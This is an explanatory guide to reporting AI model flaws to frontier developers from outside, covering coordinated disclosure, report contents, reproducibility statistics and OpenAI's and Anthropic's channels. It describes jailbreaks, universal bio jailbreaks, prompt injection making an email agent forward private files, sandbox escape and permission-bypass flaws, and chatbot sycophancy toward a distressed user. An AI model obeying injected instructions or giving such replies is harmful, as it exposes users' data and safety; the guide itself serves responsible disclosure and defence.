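# Reporting safety issues to frontier AI developers from outside: the official channels, and why direct messages to staff are a weak route

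## What outside reporting is, and the practices it borrows from software security

Outside reporting means telling a company about a fault in its AI system when the person who found the fault does not work there. The companies that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. People use these models in chat products and in other firms' software, and faults occur in both. The people who report them include professional security researchers, academics, staff of safety organisations, and ordinary users who come across a fault by chance.

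An outside reporter works from what a developer's product does in public view, and depends largely on the terms the developer chooses to offer. A whistleblower is an employee who exposes wrongdoing by their own employer, drawing on inside knowledge, and may be protected by employment law.

AI developers took most of their terms and procedures for outside reporting from software security, where companies and outsiders have spent more than thirty years learning how to pass on dangerous information. Many of these practices suit AI models well enough, but some are a poor fit.

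### Why developers need outsiders

Every large developer tests its models before release. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that this testing cannot catch every critical flaw, particularly once people use a system in settings that nobody considered during development. Outsiders far outnumber the company's testers, know subjects the testers do not, try methods the testers would not think of, and have no stake in the result. The paper cites an external audit of LinkedIn's system for ranking job candidates, in which independent researchers looked for gender and racial bias. Their findings complemented the company's own evaluations.

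Government security agencies hold the same view of software in general. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain advise suppliers to work with outside researchers because internal teams may miss vulnerabilities. Their joint guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), is the most recent official account of how to do so. Longpre and colleagues cite some evidence for this advice, from studies in which disclosure by outsiders improved security and made companies release patches much sooner. Those studies cover established industries and conventional software, though, and the benefit carries over to AI only to the extent that developers can act on reports about models as software companies act on reports about code.

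### Flaws, vulnerabilities, jailbreaks, hazards and incidents

Reporters and developers often misunderstand each other because they use these terms differently. The table applies each term to an imaginary airline whose booking assistant runs on a developer's model.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or usage policy | The assistant offers worse rebooking options to passengers with foreign-sounding names |
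| Security vulnerability | A flaw that gives someone access to data, accounts or functions they should not have | A passenger can open a stranger's passport details |
| Jailbreak | An input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block | A message gets the assistant to write instructions for making a poison |
| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident | The assistant can cancel bookings without asking for confirmation |
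| Incident | An event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened | The assistant has cancelled a family's flights and left them stranded |

"Flaw" covers all the other terms except "incident", which means something a flaw has already led to. A jailbreak is universal if it works across many kinds of harmful request.

The distinction that causes the most trouble is between a jailbreak and a security vulnerability. The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), managed by the non-profit MITRE. Under its definition, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The poison instructions in the table don't expose anyone's data or stop anything from running. They are clearly a safety problem, but a security team that applies the CVE definition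 strictly could reject the report.

Researchers have proposed the term "flaw" to cover what that definition leaves out, but they define it differently. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Longpre and colleagues count anything that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy. Under the first definition, reporters must judge a model against its developer's own documentation, so vague documentation gives them little basis for showing that a behaviour is a flaw. To address this, Cattell and colleagues ask developers to publish fuller statements of intent and to widen the scope when people commonly use a model in ways its developers didn't foresee.

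### Where coordinated disclosure comes from

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet. According to APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*, a post-mortem meeting at the National Computer Security Center followed, and the US defence research agency DARPA formed the Computer Emergency Response Team as a focal point for internet users' security concerns. The team, which is now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), was the world's first computer security incident response team, according to SEI. CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities since 1988, by its own account in *Why We Wrote This Guide*.

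Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and telling only the company. Immediate publication gives attackers an advantage until the flaw is fixed. If only the company knows, users are unaware of the risk, and someone less scrupulous may find the same flaw in the meantime. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the affected companies privately, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. In *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, CERT/CC calls disclosure a "wicked problem" and says that no formula minimises the harm. It reduces the process to two questions, what to do with the knowledge and who else needs it, which everyone involved keeps asking until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

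Most vendors of conventional software now accept responsible disclosure, and regulators have begun to insist on it. CISA requires US federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on suppliers who operate there. AI is some way behind. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares AI red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) with the older security practice, and lists responsible disclosure among the things the AI side still lacks. The paper treats the established institutions of software security as the model to follow.

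### The instruments

A reporter first needs a security contact, which is the address or form that a company publishes for receiving reports. For years the only common convention was an email address beginning with "security", which came with no explanation of the rules. *RFC 9116*, a specification by Foudil and Shafranovich from April 2022, defined a small text file called security.txt that people and programs can find at a fixed place on a company's website. The file must contain at least one contact and an expiry date, so that nobody relies on an outdated address, and it may link to the company's policy. Anthropic's file, for example, links to a submission form on the platform HackerOne and to the company's disclosure policy, and it expires at the end of 2026.

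The policy behind such a link is a vulnerability disclosure policy, or VDP. It sets out where to report, which systems and kinds of flaw the company accepts reports about (the scope), and how the company will treat reporters. It does not promise payment. CISA recommends making the scope as wide as possible, reasoning that arbitrary limits don't constrain attackers. It also recommends safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith research that follows the policy's rules. These rules usually forbid copying data, disrupting a service or tricking staff, and limit testers to the least intrusion needed to confirm the problem.

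In a bug bounty, the company also pays for findings it accepts. Bounties may be open to everyone or only to invited researchers, and companies often run them through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, whose staff can help sort the reports. In *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which requires federal agencies to have a VDP, CISA notes that bounties can improve security but does not require them. It also warns that they may increase low-quality submissions. Some AI developers also have policy programmes, which are standing arrangements with outside researchers other than bounties, such as special access, invited testing or a named policy contact.

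However a report arrives, someone has to triage it, which means first checking whether it is real and in scope, how severe it is, and which team owns it. The embargo is the agreed period during which the reporter does not publish. When a flaw affects several companies, or a company and a reporter cannot work together, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass the report to everyone concerned and manage publication.

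A direct message (a private message to an individual employee by social media, chat or personal email) bypasses all of these practices. CISA advises companies to keep vulnerability reports separate even from their own customer-support channels, where staff may overlook them or accidentally disclose them.

### One bug, from discovery to advisory

Suppose a company sells invoicing software that accountancy firms install on their own servers. A researcher notices that changing one number in a web request opens another client's invoices. She confirms it with two test accounts of her own and goes no further.

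The researcher finds the company's security.txt, reads the policy and sends a report with a summary, the steps to reproduce the problem and her estimate of its impact. CISA suggests that suppliers acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days. A triage analyst repeats the steps, sees the wrong invoices, rates the bug serious and assigns it to the team that wrote that part of the program. The company and the researcher agree on a publication date.

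The engineers write a fix and, if they follow CISA's advice, send it to the researcher to check, since she knows the bug best. They also search the program for other instances of the same mistake. Had the fault been in a component that other companies also use, this would be the time to bring in a coordinator, because each extra party makes the timing harder to coordinate and a leak more likely. If attackers began using the bug before the agreed date, that would be a strong reason to publish sooner.

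The company then obtains a CVE identifier, a standard label that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. On the agreed day it releases the fix with an advisory that describes the problem, scores its severity, tells customers what to do and credits the researcher. CISA, which runs its own coordination service, aims for the coordinator, company and reporter to "all disclose simultaneously" (*Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*). Each accountancy firm's invoices remain at risk until it installs the update, and CERT/CC counts this deployment as a separate phase.

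### What changes when the product is a model

Much of what an AI company runs is ordinary software, and a security flaw in its login page or billing system can go through the same steps as the invoicing bug. Cattell and colleagues note that machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch have CVE entries like other code. The steps are harder to apply to the behaviour of the model itself.

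The invoicing bug worked every time, but a model's output is probabilistic, so the same request may produce a harmful answer once and harmless ones on the next nine tries. Users also expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is nearly useless, and a report of thousands of missed emails may lead only to an update of the training data, but a repeatable method of getting past the filter is useful. A developer would consider some other outputs unacceptable even once. For much of what falls between these extremes, a reporter needs to show how often the problem happens, which a single screenshot cannot do.

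This allows disputes that the invoicing company never faced. A reporter can collect damning examples from a system that is performing within its known error rate, and a developer can reject a valid report by citing statistics that no outsider can check. Cattell and colleagues proposed an independent panel to settle such cases, and the organisers of a public testing event at the DEF CON 32 security conference tried one. Longpre and colleagues take the event as proof that the arrangement is feasible. However, it was an organised exercise with detailed documentation of the model and a dedicated reporting platform, which is an easier setting than a live commercial product.

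Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair. The invoicing team could correct a few lines of code, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model, alter its architecture or redefine its purpose, and none of these is a clean patch. The first CVE for a problem caused by a machine-learning model concerned a product from the security firm Proofpoint. Outsiders could use the system's scores to build a copy of its classifier. The mitigation limited the information the interface gave out, which contained the weakness but did not change the model.

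Sometimes it is unclear who should fix a flaw. CERT/CC once published a note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. Manipulated inputs can cause any of these classifiers to misclassify. CERT/CC could not work out whom to notify, because the inventors of the method had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

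A flaw can also recur in models from several companies. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors, so the person who found the flaw has to tell each one. Lauren McIlvenny of the SEI similarly observes in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that reports often go to a single vendor because the reporter isn't looking across all the others that may share the weakness. Conventional software has shared faults too, but the maintainer of a common component can often write one fix for everybody. Developers who trained their models separately may each need their own fix. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would route reports by tag, so that Meta, for instance, would receive all reports tagged with the name of its Llama models. FLARE-AI, an open-source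 reporting form, is an early attempt at such routing.

Finally, most people use models that run on the developer's servers, where the version can change without notice. Cattell and colleagues note that a problem can't be reproduced after it is fixed, and that CVE entries for hosted services are rare. In 2024 they counted only two CVEs for machine-learning systems. When researchers found a way to bypass the security firm Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about it, but it received no CVE. As a result, there are few public records of model flaws, and a reporter whose finding stops working often cannot tell whether the developer fixed it, an unrelated update removed it, or the model happened to answer differently.

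## Preparing a finding: what kind it is and what the report must contain

Before writing a report, a reporter should work out what kind of finding they have, because that determines which channel to use. Many of the AI flaw researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, or could not tell which channel applied to which flaw.

### Sorting the finding

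The FLARE-AI form, which Longpre and colleagues designed after surveying 12 existing reporting systems, opens with three yes-or-no questions. They are a useful way to sort a finding even for someone who ends up reporting it elsewhere:

- Has the flaw already caused harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

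If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the ordinary process and directs the person to the authorities. Otherwise, the other two answers suggest which of the form's four report types fits. If harm has occurred, the natural label is a security incident when an attacker could use the flaw and a real-world incident when not. A flaw that has harmed nobody yet is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it and a hazard if not.

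"Vulnerability" here includes jailbreaks, so a reporter choosing a channel also needs to ask whether the flaw gives anyone improper access. OpenAI (2026) directs findings of improper access to its Security Bug Bounty. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, takes abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability.

The table sorts five invented findings, none of which involves child sexual abuse material.

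| Finding | Harm already? | Useful to an attacker? | Improper access? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user opens her chat history and finds a stranger's conversations | Yes, to the stranger's privacy | Yes | Yes | Security channel, at once |
| An email agent obeys instructions hidden in a message and forwards private files to the sender | No, the tester owns both accounts | Yes | Arguably | Safety bounty if there is one, otherwise the security channel |
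| One prompt gets a model to answer almost any harmful question | None known | Yes | No | Model-safety channel |
| A chatbot agrees with a distressed user that nobody would miss him | Possibly | No | No | Model-safety or content-reporting channel |
| A developer's access key sits in a public code repository | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Security channel, at once |

The hijacked agent is the hardest to classify. In this attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, the attacker puts text where an agent will read it, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. The victim loses private data, which looks like a security problem, but the cause is how the model processes text, and no line of code is obviously wrong. OpenAI lists prompt injection under its safety programme. Its staff can also move reports between the two programmes, so choosing the wrong one will probably delay a report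 rather than sink it.

Misfiling a jailbreak can have worse consequences. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its Safety Bug Bounty and takes them through occasional private campaigns. Its security bounty also excludes them, because model-safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and OpenAI directs reporters to a separate form for model behaviour. A reporter should also be careful with the word "universal". OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), a private campaign, offered its top prize for a single prompt that got answers to all ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would earn less than half as much. Someone whose prompt has worked on two questions has a jailbreak but doesn't yet know whether it is universal.

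The case of the distressed user involves no attacker or break-in, so a security team has little to work with. If the person may be in danger, emergency help comes before any report. The most important fact to report is whether harm followed, because harm turns a flaw into an incident. OpenAI says it may consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A reporter who can name such a step has a better case than one who only supplies an upsetting transcript.

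The leaked key isn't a model flaw, and the reporter has nothing to reproduce. They should send its location and let the company check whether it works, since trying the key would be unauthorised access. A key that appears in a chatbot's reply needs more caution because it may be fabricated, and OpenAI's security bounty excludes secrets fabricated by a model.

### What the triager needs

FLARE-AI has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, a classification of the flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and a timestamp. Contact details are optional. The full form has up to 30 fields, but reporters see only those that fit their earlier answers. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents this design as a compromise between reporters, who want a short form, and recipients, who want detail. The six required fields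 are enough to submit a report, but a triager will often need more to act on it.

There is good evidence on which omissions matter, though it comes from conventional software. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects to see which ones maintainers confirmed. Among the 68,773 reports with a clear verdict, the odds of confirmation were about a third lower when the report left out the affected component. They were roughly a fifth lower when it left out any one of the triggering conditions, the steps to reproduce, the expected behaviour or the observed behaviour. These are correlations, and people who write incomplete reports may also be worse at recognising real bugs.

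Liu and colleagues found no measurable effect from leaving out details of the environment, such as the version and the operating system. That result probably doesn't apply to AI models. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a name like Claude covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, an API (the interface other programs use) or another company's product. Without those details, developers may not know what to fix.

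A report on a model flaw should therefore contain:

- The exact model and version, with any special mode such as extended thinking. A fix for one version may do nothing for another.
- The access route: website, app, API or another firm's product. The safeguards around the same model can differ from one to the next.
- The date, the time with its time zone, and the session identifier if the product shows one. The developer can then find the conversation in its own logs, even if the model has changed since.
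- The settings, such as language, connected tools, memory and custom instructions. The reporter's country belongs here too, because local law may apply. Some developers asked Longpre and colleagues for it because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.
- The steps, starting from a new conversation, since earlier messages can influence later answers.
- The number of runs and the number of failures.
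- The expected behaviour and the observed behaviour, as two separate statements. The first should cite the policy or documentation that the second breaches.
- An argument for the severity: who could suffer harm, how badly, and what an attacker would need.
- Other models or products with the same flaw, and whether the reporter tested them or only suspects them. Carnegie Mellon University's account of FLARE-AI includes third-party integrators, the firms that build a developer's model into their own products.
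- Whether the flaw is already public, whether anyone else has received the report, and whether the reporter plans to publish. Recipients called this critical for setting priorities, yet among the forms in the survey only those of CERT/CC and Google asked for it.

Severity is easy to understate when each case looks minor. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted gave the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, which hardly matters in one answer but might across a whole population of users. FLARE-AI now has separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society, and a reporter using any other form can make the same distinction in a sentence.

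Naming the system correctly can be difficult from outside. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the public testing event at DEF CON 32, which tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a separate safety filter. While processing reports, the organisers discovered that they had connected the filter more permissively than they expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of guaranteeing a refusal, which left the system more open to jailbreaks. Participants couldn't see how the filter was connected, and users of commercial products usually can't see such details either. A report is therefore safer if it describes the behaviour of the whole product and labels any theory about the cause as a guess.

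Many reporters now use AI to prepare their reports. Liu and colleagues found that reports had more than twice the odds of confirmation when AI had helped to reproduce and test the bug, while AI help with the writing made no detectable difference. But maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers (scripts or instructions for triggering the bug), compared with 5.1% of other reproducers. Anyone who attaches an AI-generated script should run it first to check that it does what the report claims.

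### How many runs are enough

McGregor and colleagues call a flaw report "a scientific argument", and most of the 200 reports they received at DEF CON argued too weakly to pass the first stage of review. Reports were most often rejected because they gave only one example of a known failure, without showing that it was systematic.

One participant, a security engineer, first submitted single prompts that drew out harmful answers, and was frustrated when the panel would not pay for them. The organisers then offered $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for demonstrations of systematic failure, but they received so many jailbreaks that they withdrew the $50 award for jailbreaks after the first day. After several conversations with the panel, he built broader demonstrations and earned $2,350. Experts in the room could explain to him what they wanted, help that a person filling in a web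 form does not have.

For reports of an attacker's text hijacking a victim's agent, OpenAI says the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* gives a vaguer requirement for the Safety Bug Bounty in general, that issues must be "consistently reproducible".

Suppose a tester tries a hijack 20 times and it works 14 times. The observed rate is 70%, comfortably over the line. However, 20 runs are only a sample of what the agent would do over thousands, and the long-run rate could be lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate how much lower or higher. If p is the observed share of successes and n the number of runs, the interval is

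(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the centre is 0.668 and the margin is 0.187, so the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The lower end is just under OpenAI's threshold. If the tester doubles the work and gets 28 successes in 40, the observed rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 55% to 82% and lies wholly above 50%.

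This calculation is only an illustration, since OpenAI's announcement does not require a confidence interval and, on a plain reading, 14 out of 20 already satisfies the rule. It is useful because a triager will repeat the test and may get a different result. Even if the true rate is 70%, a triager who makes five attempts has about a one in six chance of seeing two or fewer successes, and may conclude that the hijack doesn't work reliably. A reporter can reduce that risk by stating the rate and suggesting how many attempts to make. Very reliable flaws need fewer runs, since ten successes in ten runs give an interval of about 72% to 100%.

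All of this assumes that the tester reports every run. If a hijack works exactly half the time, a batch of 20 attempts will produce 14 or more successes about 6% of the time. If the tester runs three batches and reports only the best, that chance rises to about 16%. At DEF CON the platform recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not report only the model's failures. Without such a platform, a reporter has to fix the number of runs in advance, start each one in a new session, and keep the complete log. They should also write down beforehand what counts as a failure. McGregor and colleagues thought a tool for classifying outputs by hand would have been the most powerful addition to their DEF CON event.

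The 50% rule does not fit every finding. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 3 of 50 simulated conversations with a distressed person, the rate is 6%, with an interval of about 2% to 16%. That rate would be low for a hijack, but it is alarming for a product that many vulnerable people use. One real transcript of such a reply is enough reason to report immediately and measure the rate later. A cross-account leak is a reason to stop testing after the first run, because each repetition may expose another person's data.

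### Evidence that is safe to send

The evidence should be limited to what the developer needs to confirm the flaw. OpenAI's security bounty rules limit testers to their own accounts unless OpenAI authorises others. Testers who encounter other people's data must stop, report it immediately and delete all copies. ITPro reports that the Safety Bug Bounty likewise requires any account used as the victim to be the researcher's own test account.

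The instruction to delete is a problem for the user who found a stranger's conversations, because a screenshot would be the most convincing proof but is also a copy of the stranger's data. She can instead record the exact time, her own account, the page she was on and the sort of thing she saw ("about ten conversation titles, in Portuguese"), which the developer can check against its logs. Some claims need very little evidence. For a claim that code has escaped the sandbox, the sealed environment in which ChatGPT runs programs, OpenAI requires the output of one short system command that shows what machine the code ran on.

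If a report needs a screenshot or log, the reporter should first remove names, email addresses, passwords and access keys. Covering text with a solid block is safer than blurring it. Web addresses and file names are worth checking too, because they can contain account numbers or login tokens. The last few characters of a leaked key are enough to identify it.

Sensitive reports also need protection in transit. OpenAI asks people to encrypt reports of security incidents, and its security.txt file links to a public key for this purpose. Only the holder of the matching private key can read a message encrypted with the public key. Email encryption usually leaves the subject line readable, so a subject such as "Security report" is safer than a summary of the flaw.

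A jailbreak report carries a different danger, because the proof may be instructions for hurting people. The developer needs to know that the safeguard failed, but rarely needs the full instructions from the reporter. The subject, the number of test questions the model answered and the session identifiers are usually enough for a first report. The reporter can say that a transcript exists and ask how to send it. They should not ask the model for more detail than the claim requires, try out what it produced, or paste the output into another AI service for grading, which would give one more company a copy. The prompt should be handled as carefully as the answer, because others could reuse it.

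Material showing child sexual abuse, whether real or synthetic, must never go into a report, even an encrypted one to a developer's security team. Longpre and colleagues class these cases as strict-liability offences, meaning that a person can be guilty without any bad intent, and warn that even possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that neither confining a system to artistic imagery nor hosting it in another country guarantees a safe harbour. It identifies generating the material as the main offence and the user as the offender. A tester who prompts a model to see whether it will comply is in the same position as that user. Nobody should try to reproduce such a flaw except under an arrangement with clear legal authority, and the report should not include the log of runs that would strengthen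 other reports.

Child-safety specialists recommended a two-track system to Longpre and colleagues for reporting child sexual abuse material. The evidence goes to a body that can lawfully receive it, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. A separate report, with no images or prompts, states which model is affected and that someone has flagged a risk of this material. Some of the specialists wanted to remove free-text boxes from that second report, because a detailed description could itself count as distribution. A person who comes across such material should follow the receiving body's instructions before saving, copying or forwarding anything, and get legal advice if they are unsure. Google sends people who find illegal content to a legal reporting process separate from its vulnerability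 programme.

American providers are themselves legally required to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline, according to Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?*, and NCMEC passes the reports to the appropriate law-enforcement agency. An outsider shouldn't assume that the provider has reported the material, or that its report was complete. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that mainstream platforms report the material they discover but don't systematically try to determine and state whether AI generated it, which leaves NCMEC and the police to work that out. A reporter who knows that the material came from a model, and which one, should tell the receiving body.

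Researchers can do useful work in this area without handling illegal material. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) examines the law on child sexual abuse material and on intimate images shared without consent. The team consulted specialists in policy and law enforcement, showed them a draft before submitting it, and did not generate, access or handle anything illegal.

### A model report

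The report below is about Marlow, an invented reading assistant from an invented company, Tern. The flaw is harmless, but the report has the same parts as a serious one. It includes English runs for comparison, because without them Tern could not tell whether the problem occurred only in Spanish or throughout the product. It also suggests a fix, because programmes may reward one. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, for instance, lists clear recommended steps among the conditions for the top awards.

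| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Marlow gives away the endings of novels when a reader asks in Spanish about chapter one |
| Kind of finding | Hazard. No known harm, no use to an attacker, no improper access, no child sexual abuse material |
| System | Marlow 2.3, standard mode, on Tern's website, with a free account in Ireland. Memory off, no custom instructions |
| Date | 14 September 2026, 10:05 to 11:40 UTC. Session identifiers are in the attached log |
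| Steps | Open a new conversation. Ask in Spanish for a summary of the first chapter of a novel on the attached list. Check whether the reply describes how the novel ends. Repeat in English |
| Expected behaviour | Under section 4 of Tern's usage policy, Marlow does not reveal an ending unless the reader asks for it |
| Observed behaviour | In Spanish, Marlow revealed the ending in 18 of 40 runs (45%, 95% interval about 31% to 60%). In English it did so in 1 of 40 (2.5%, interval about 0.4% to 13%) |
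| Method | 40 novels, one run for each in each language. The tester chose the list and the number of runs in advance. Two readers judged every reply separately and agreed on all 80 |
| Severity | Low. It spoils a book and endangers nobody, but it could affect anyone who uses Marlow in Spanish |
| Possible cause | A guess: the instruction about endings may work only in English |
| Other systems | Not tested. Tern's mobile app may use the same model |
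| Suggested fix | Apply the rule on endings in every supported language, then rerun the attached list |
| Public status | Not public. Nobody else has received this report. The tester has no plans to publish before Tern replies |
| Attachments | One log with all 80 prompts, replies, times and judgements. It contains no personal data |
| Contact | The tester's email address, for questions and for checking a fix |

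## The channels frontier developers offer

OpenAI and Anthropic each offer at least five ways to report a finding, and the right one depends on what the finding is. The other large developers have a security programme but much more limited ways to report problems with their models' behaviour. The channels also change quickly. Between March and July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic opened or reorganised four of theirs, so even a year-old guide can direct a reporter to a closed programme.

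### Twelve reporting systems compared

The best overview is the survey behind the FLARE-AI form, in which Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems, accessed between July 2025 and January 2026. Four belonged to AI developers: Anthropic's security form on HackerOne, Google's form for AI products, and two OpenAI forms, one for security and one for content. The other eight, which take reports about any company's systems, come from CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE, Mozilla, the OECD and three public databases of AI failures.

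Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. The number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's. Longpre and colleagues also counted the kinds of information each form captured, such as the affected system or the steps to reproduce the problem. Longer forms did not always capture more. OpenAI's security form covered 11 kinds with its 7 fields, while its content form covered 8 with 12 to 15 fields.

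Nine of the systems had a route to publication, and eight had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. OpenAI's content form had neither, so if an ordinary user reports a harmful answer there, probably nobody outside OpenAI will hear of it.

In conversations held between June and August 2025, before several of today's channels existed, Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's routes. They give no count, but report that even fewer AI researchers knew of CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. More channels don't necessarily reduce confusion. Longpre and colleagues observe that developers often publish two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which makes it harder to know where to write, and that many people post jailbreaks on social media instead. The FLARE-AI website now has a directory of 15 reporting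 systems, with a note on when to use each one.

### OpenAI

OpenAI launched its oldest channel, the Security Bug Bounty, on the Bugcrowd platform in April 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). It accepts reports of conventional security vulnerabilities.

The Safety Bug Bounty also runs on Bugcrowd and, according to SecurityWeek, follows the same rules with several additions. OpenAI divides the program's scope into three categories.

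OpenAI's broadest category is agentic risk, which covers products that act on a user's behalf, such as ChatGPT Agent, and the tools they reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. It includes prompt injection and agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. OpenAI also considers other harmful actions by an agent if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. Anyone who tests an MCP connection must also follow the terms of the company whose service it reaches.

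Another category covers model outputs that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information related to reasoning, and any other flaw that exposes the company's proprietary information.

The last category is account and platform integrity, which covers problems such as bypassing controls against automated use, manipulating the signals that make an account look trustworthy, and evading a ban. OpenAI's rules treat ban evasion as a safety problem, but access to features or data beyond a user's permissions is a security problem and belongs in the Security Bug Bounty. Staff from both bounties triage the reports and can transfer them between the two programs.

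Despite its name, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty does not accept every report of a harmful answer. It excludes general breaches of OpenAI's content policy unless the reporter can demonstrate an effect on safety or a potential for abuse. For example, it excludes jailbreaks that make the model rude or produce information anybody could find with a search engine.

OpenAI has a private programme for the most dangerous jailbreaks. It began as a series of short campaigns. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to attack ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI accepted applications for the next campaign, on GPT-5, from 25 August to 15 September 2025, and testing began the next day, so a researcher who found a universal jailbreak in October was too late to apply.

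In July OpenAI (2026) turned its latest campaign into a permanent Bio Bounty Program, with applications open all year. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, need an existing ChatGPT account, and sign a confidentiality agreement if OpenAI accepts them. The programme covers universal jailbreaks that defeat OpenAI's own set of biosafety questions. Since 27 July the only model in scope has been GPT-5.6, and OpenAI tells participants about later changes. The earlier campaigns also asked about chemistry, but OpenAI describes the current programme only in terms of biology, so someone whose jailbreak yields chemical-weapons instructions should ask whether it qualifies.

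Everyone else can report to OpenAI through two forms. The content form is for users and developers who see output that breaks OpenAI's policies, such as a chatbot's cruel reply to a distressed person. The model-behaviour form suits jailbreaks found by people outside the Bio Bounty Program. Longpre and colleagues found that more than one of OpenAI's options may cover the same category, so a reporter who can't decide between the forms hasn't necessarily misunderstood them.

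Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that these channels are inadequate because a researcher who doesn't get into a bounty programme, or refuses its confidentiality terms, has nowhere to disclose a weapons-related jailbreak safely to a developer. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Both know the channels at first hand and are campaigning for new ones. Their criticism is largely fair for OpenAI but fits Anthropic less well. A general feedback form lets an outsider tell OpenAI something, but it is a poor place for a detailed report on a universal jailbreak.

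### Anthropic's security bounty

In May 2026 Anthropic closed its vulnerability disclosure programme on HackerOne to new reports and directed everyone to its security bounty, which had run alongside it (Anthropic, 2026).

The bounty seems to have opened to the public on the same day, 7 May. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026) relays Anthropic's announcement of the opening. The site is a news aggregator and would be weak evidence on its own, but Anthropic sent all its outside reporters to the programme, which it would hardly have done if only invited researchers could enter.

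Anthropic's bug bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. Anthropic wants each report to include a working demonstration and to cover one vulnerability, unless the reporter has to combine several to show the impact. It may reject unverified reports from automated scanners or AI tools. Testers must create their accounts with a HackerOne email alias and add their HackerOne name to each request, which helps Anthropic tell their traffic from an attacker's. A customer who finds a leak by accident in her ordinary account won't have done either, but she can explain how she found it. Anthropic says it takes all good-faith reports seriously and acknowledges them within three business days.

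Some of the rules concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It normally asks for permission before running a command. Anthropic is working on a general fix for flaws that let commands run without this permission, and will probably close new reports of such flaws as duplicates if the fix covers them. Users can also let Claude Code edit files without asking each time. If another program then runs a file edited this way, Anthropic holds the user responsible and does not count the result as a vulnerability.

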